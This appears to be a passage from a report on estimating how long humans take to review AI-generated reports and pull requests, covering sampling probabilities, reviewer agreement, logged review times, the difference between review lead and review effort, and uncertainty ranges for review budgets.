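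Suppose half of all reports are sound and the other half contain two false claims each. A reviewer checks five claims chosen at random and passes the report if she finds none of them false. A 10-claim report that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. An 80-claim report that passes has a 53% chance, barely above the 50% chance it had before the check. To be at least 80% sure of a report that passes, she has to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. At four minutes per claim, that takes 20 minutes for the short report and 160 for the long one.

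The problem is smaller if longer reports contain more errors. When a fifth of the claims in every faulty report are false, the chance that a passing report is sound falls only from 82% to 76%. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed their formula with simulated checks of claims from fact-checking collections, assuming that the checker never makes a mistake. They didn't test people or real AI reports. Their result is still a reason to be suspicious when recorded review times barely increase with report length, because reviewers may be checking a smaller share of longer reports.

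For long agent runs, a single review may not be enough. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students read the records of failed runs and named the step that caused the failure. Two students who read the same run agreed on the exact step 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart. At that rate of agreement, a company that requires two reviewers to name the same step needs at least 2.6 reviews per run on average, because 60% of runs need a third reviewer. Deciding whether to accept a run is easier than finding the cause of a known failure, so it may need fewer reviews.

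### Measured times at different lengths

To find out how review time grows with the length of the work, researchers would have to time people at several lengths while keeping the detection rate the same. The closest published times differ in other ways too. *Counsel* (2026) reports that annotators took about 20 minutes per run for agents on τ-bench, a customer service test, and 30 for agents on DA-Code, a data analysis test. The paper attributes the longer time to the complexity of code, not to length. The annotators were judging errors that an AI had already flagged.

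The climate report by Buck and colleagues has logged times for six sections of different lengths:

| Section | Final words | Scientists | Logged time (h:min) | Minutes per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 526 | 1 | 0:30 | 6 |
| Conclusion | 960 | 3 | 0:45 | 5 |
| Impacts and risks | 1,345 | 6 | 9:47 | 44 |
| Physical basis | 1,400 | 3 | 3:30 | 15 |
| Tipping points | 1,662 | 4 | 4:28 | 16 |
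| Evidence for a slowdown | 2,376 | 4 | 14:48 | 37 |

The longest section has 4.5 times as many words as the shortest and took about 30 times as long. But the sections on impacts and on the physical basis are nearly equal in length, and one took 2.8 times as long as the other. The number of scientists, the difficulty of the evidence and the amount of new writing probably all contributed to these differences. A final pass over the whole report, about 7,900 words, took 7 hours and 28 minutes, or 6 minutes per 100 words, the same rate as the introduction. Since these times include both checking and writing, they are better evidence against a fixed time per word than for any particular curve relating time to length.

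A company can run a cleaner test on its own reports by planting errors at the same rate per page in versions of 10, 20 and 40 pages, assigning the versions to reviewers at random, and comparing both review times and detection rates. If reviewers find 80% of the errors in the 10-page version and 50% in the 40-page version, the times are comparable only after adjusting for that difference.

### Clock time recorded as review time

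Software projects automatically record when people open, review and merge code changes, so it's easy to measure delays for changes of any size. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites a case study at Google in which the median time to approval was under four hours overall and five hours for large changes. Those times include waiting for a reviewer, so we can't conclude from them that large changes take only a little more work to check.

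*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. After the announcement, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer in review than others by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size.

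This result does not justify adding 20% to a budget for reviewers' time, because He and colleagues measured *review lead*, the clock time from the first human review or comment until someone merges or closes the pull request. If a reviewer reads a change for 40 minutes and submits her approval at 15:00, and the author merges it at 9:00 the next morning, the review lead is 18 hours. It includes none of her 40 minutes, because the clock started when she submitted her review. If she had asked for changes instead, the review lead would also have included the time the author took to make them.

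The 20% increase in delay therefore doesn't measure how much longer reviewers worked. They wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests, without more rounds of revision, so they may have spent more time on each one. The estimate also comes from a regression on logarithms, so it describes typical delays, and total delay could have increased by a different amount.

The paper provides better evidence about how much checking took place. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment both before and after. If a company divides its review hours by all pull requests,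 its checking time per output can fall because reviewers check a smaller share of them, even if each careful review takes as long as before.

Measured delays can also be distorted when there are changes in which pull requests get a careful review. Before the surge, a tenth of the pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because more of them bypassed careful review. A manager who looked only at the overall figure might have concluded that reviewing had become faster.

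He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, which is some evidence against a sudden increase in escaped errors. They caution that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems.

By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people in open-source projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, though the effect was negligible. A maintainer can merge a change within minutes because it is easy to check or because nobody checks it.

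### What a study has to report

A company can use a study's review time in a budget if the study reports:

1. when the clock started and stopped, how it treated pauses, and how much work took place outside the tool
2. how many reviews people refused, abandoned and finished, and how much time they spent on the unfinished ones
3. the arithmetic mean or the total time, with the number of reviews and reviewers
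4. the share of outputs with errors, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and how the researchers knew which errors were present
5. the type and length of the outputs, and how much of each one the reviewers checked
6. the reviewers' expertise, pay and time limits, and whether they used AI themselves
7. the repair time, separately from the checking time

The number of reviewers matters because one person's reviews resemble each other. In a simulation by Lijo with 16 workers who did 15 tasks each, intervals calculated without accounting for this similarity contained the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%.

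If some of this information is missing, the company can use a range for each unknown, as Lijo did for repair time in GDPval. Suppose a study of similar reports gives only the median time that a tool logged for finished reviews, which was 45 minutes. The ranges below are judgments that the company should adapt to its own case.

| What is missing | Assumed range | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic mean | Spread s between 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.13 to 1.65 |
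| Unfinished reviews | From none to 100 minutes per verdict for every 60 finished | 1.00 to 1.67 |
| Work outside the tool | From none to half as much again | 1.00 to 1.50 |
| The detection rate | From the required 90% down to 60% | 1.00 to 2.51 |

A review takes 51 minutes with the lowest factor in every row and 466 minutes with the highest, or 850 to 7,770 hours for 1,000 reports. All four factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If they are independent, the company can combine their uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, using logarithms because the factors multiply. This narrows the range to 85 to 279 minutes per review around a central value of 154, or about 1,420 to 4,660 hours in total. If difficult reports cause both more abandoned reviews and more work outside the tool, the factors aren't independent and the true range is wider.

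The detection rate accounts for 60% of the remaining uncertainty (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale), so the company should measure it first. Knowing the rate exactly would shrink the range from a factor of 1.8 in each direction to about 1.5. Timing more finished reviews in the same tool would narrow the range much less.

Sometimes the only figure is one person's guess. METR reported in a March 2026 post that about 80% of its estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true length. Those were estimates of the time needed to do tasks, and guesses about review time could be more or less accurate. If the assumed three working days for each of the 53 research items from the agent groups is off by up to a factor of four, the total is between roughly 40 and 640 working days. The upper half of that range is more plausible because the researchers suspected that three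 days was too short.
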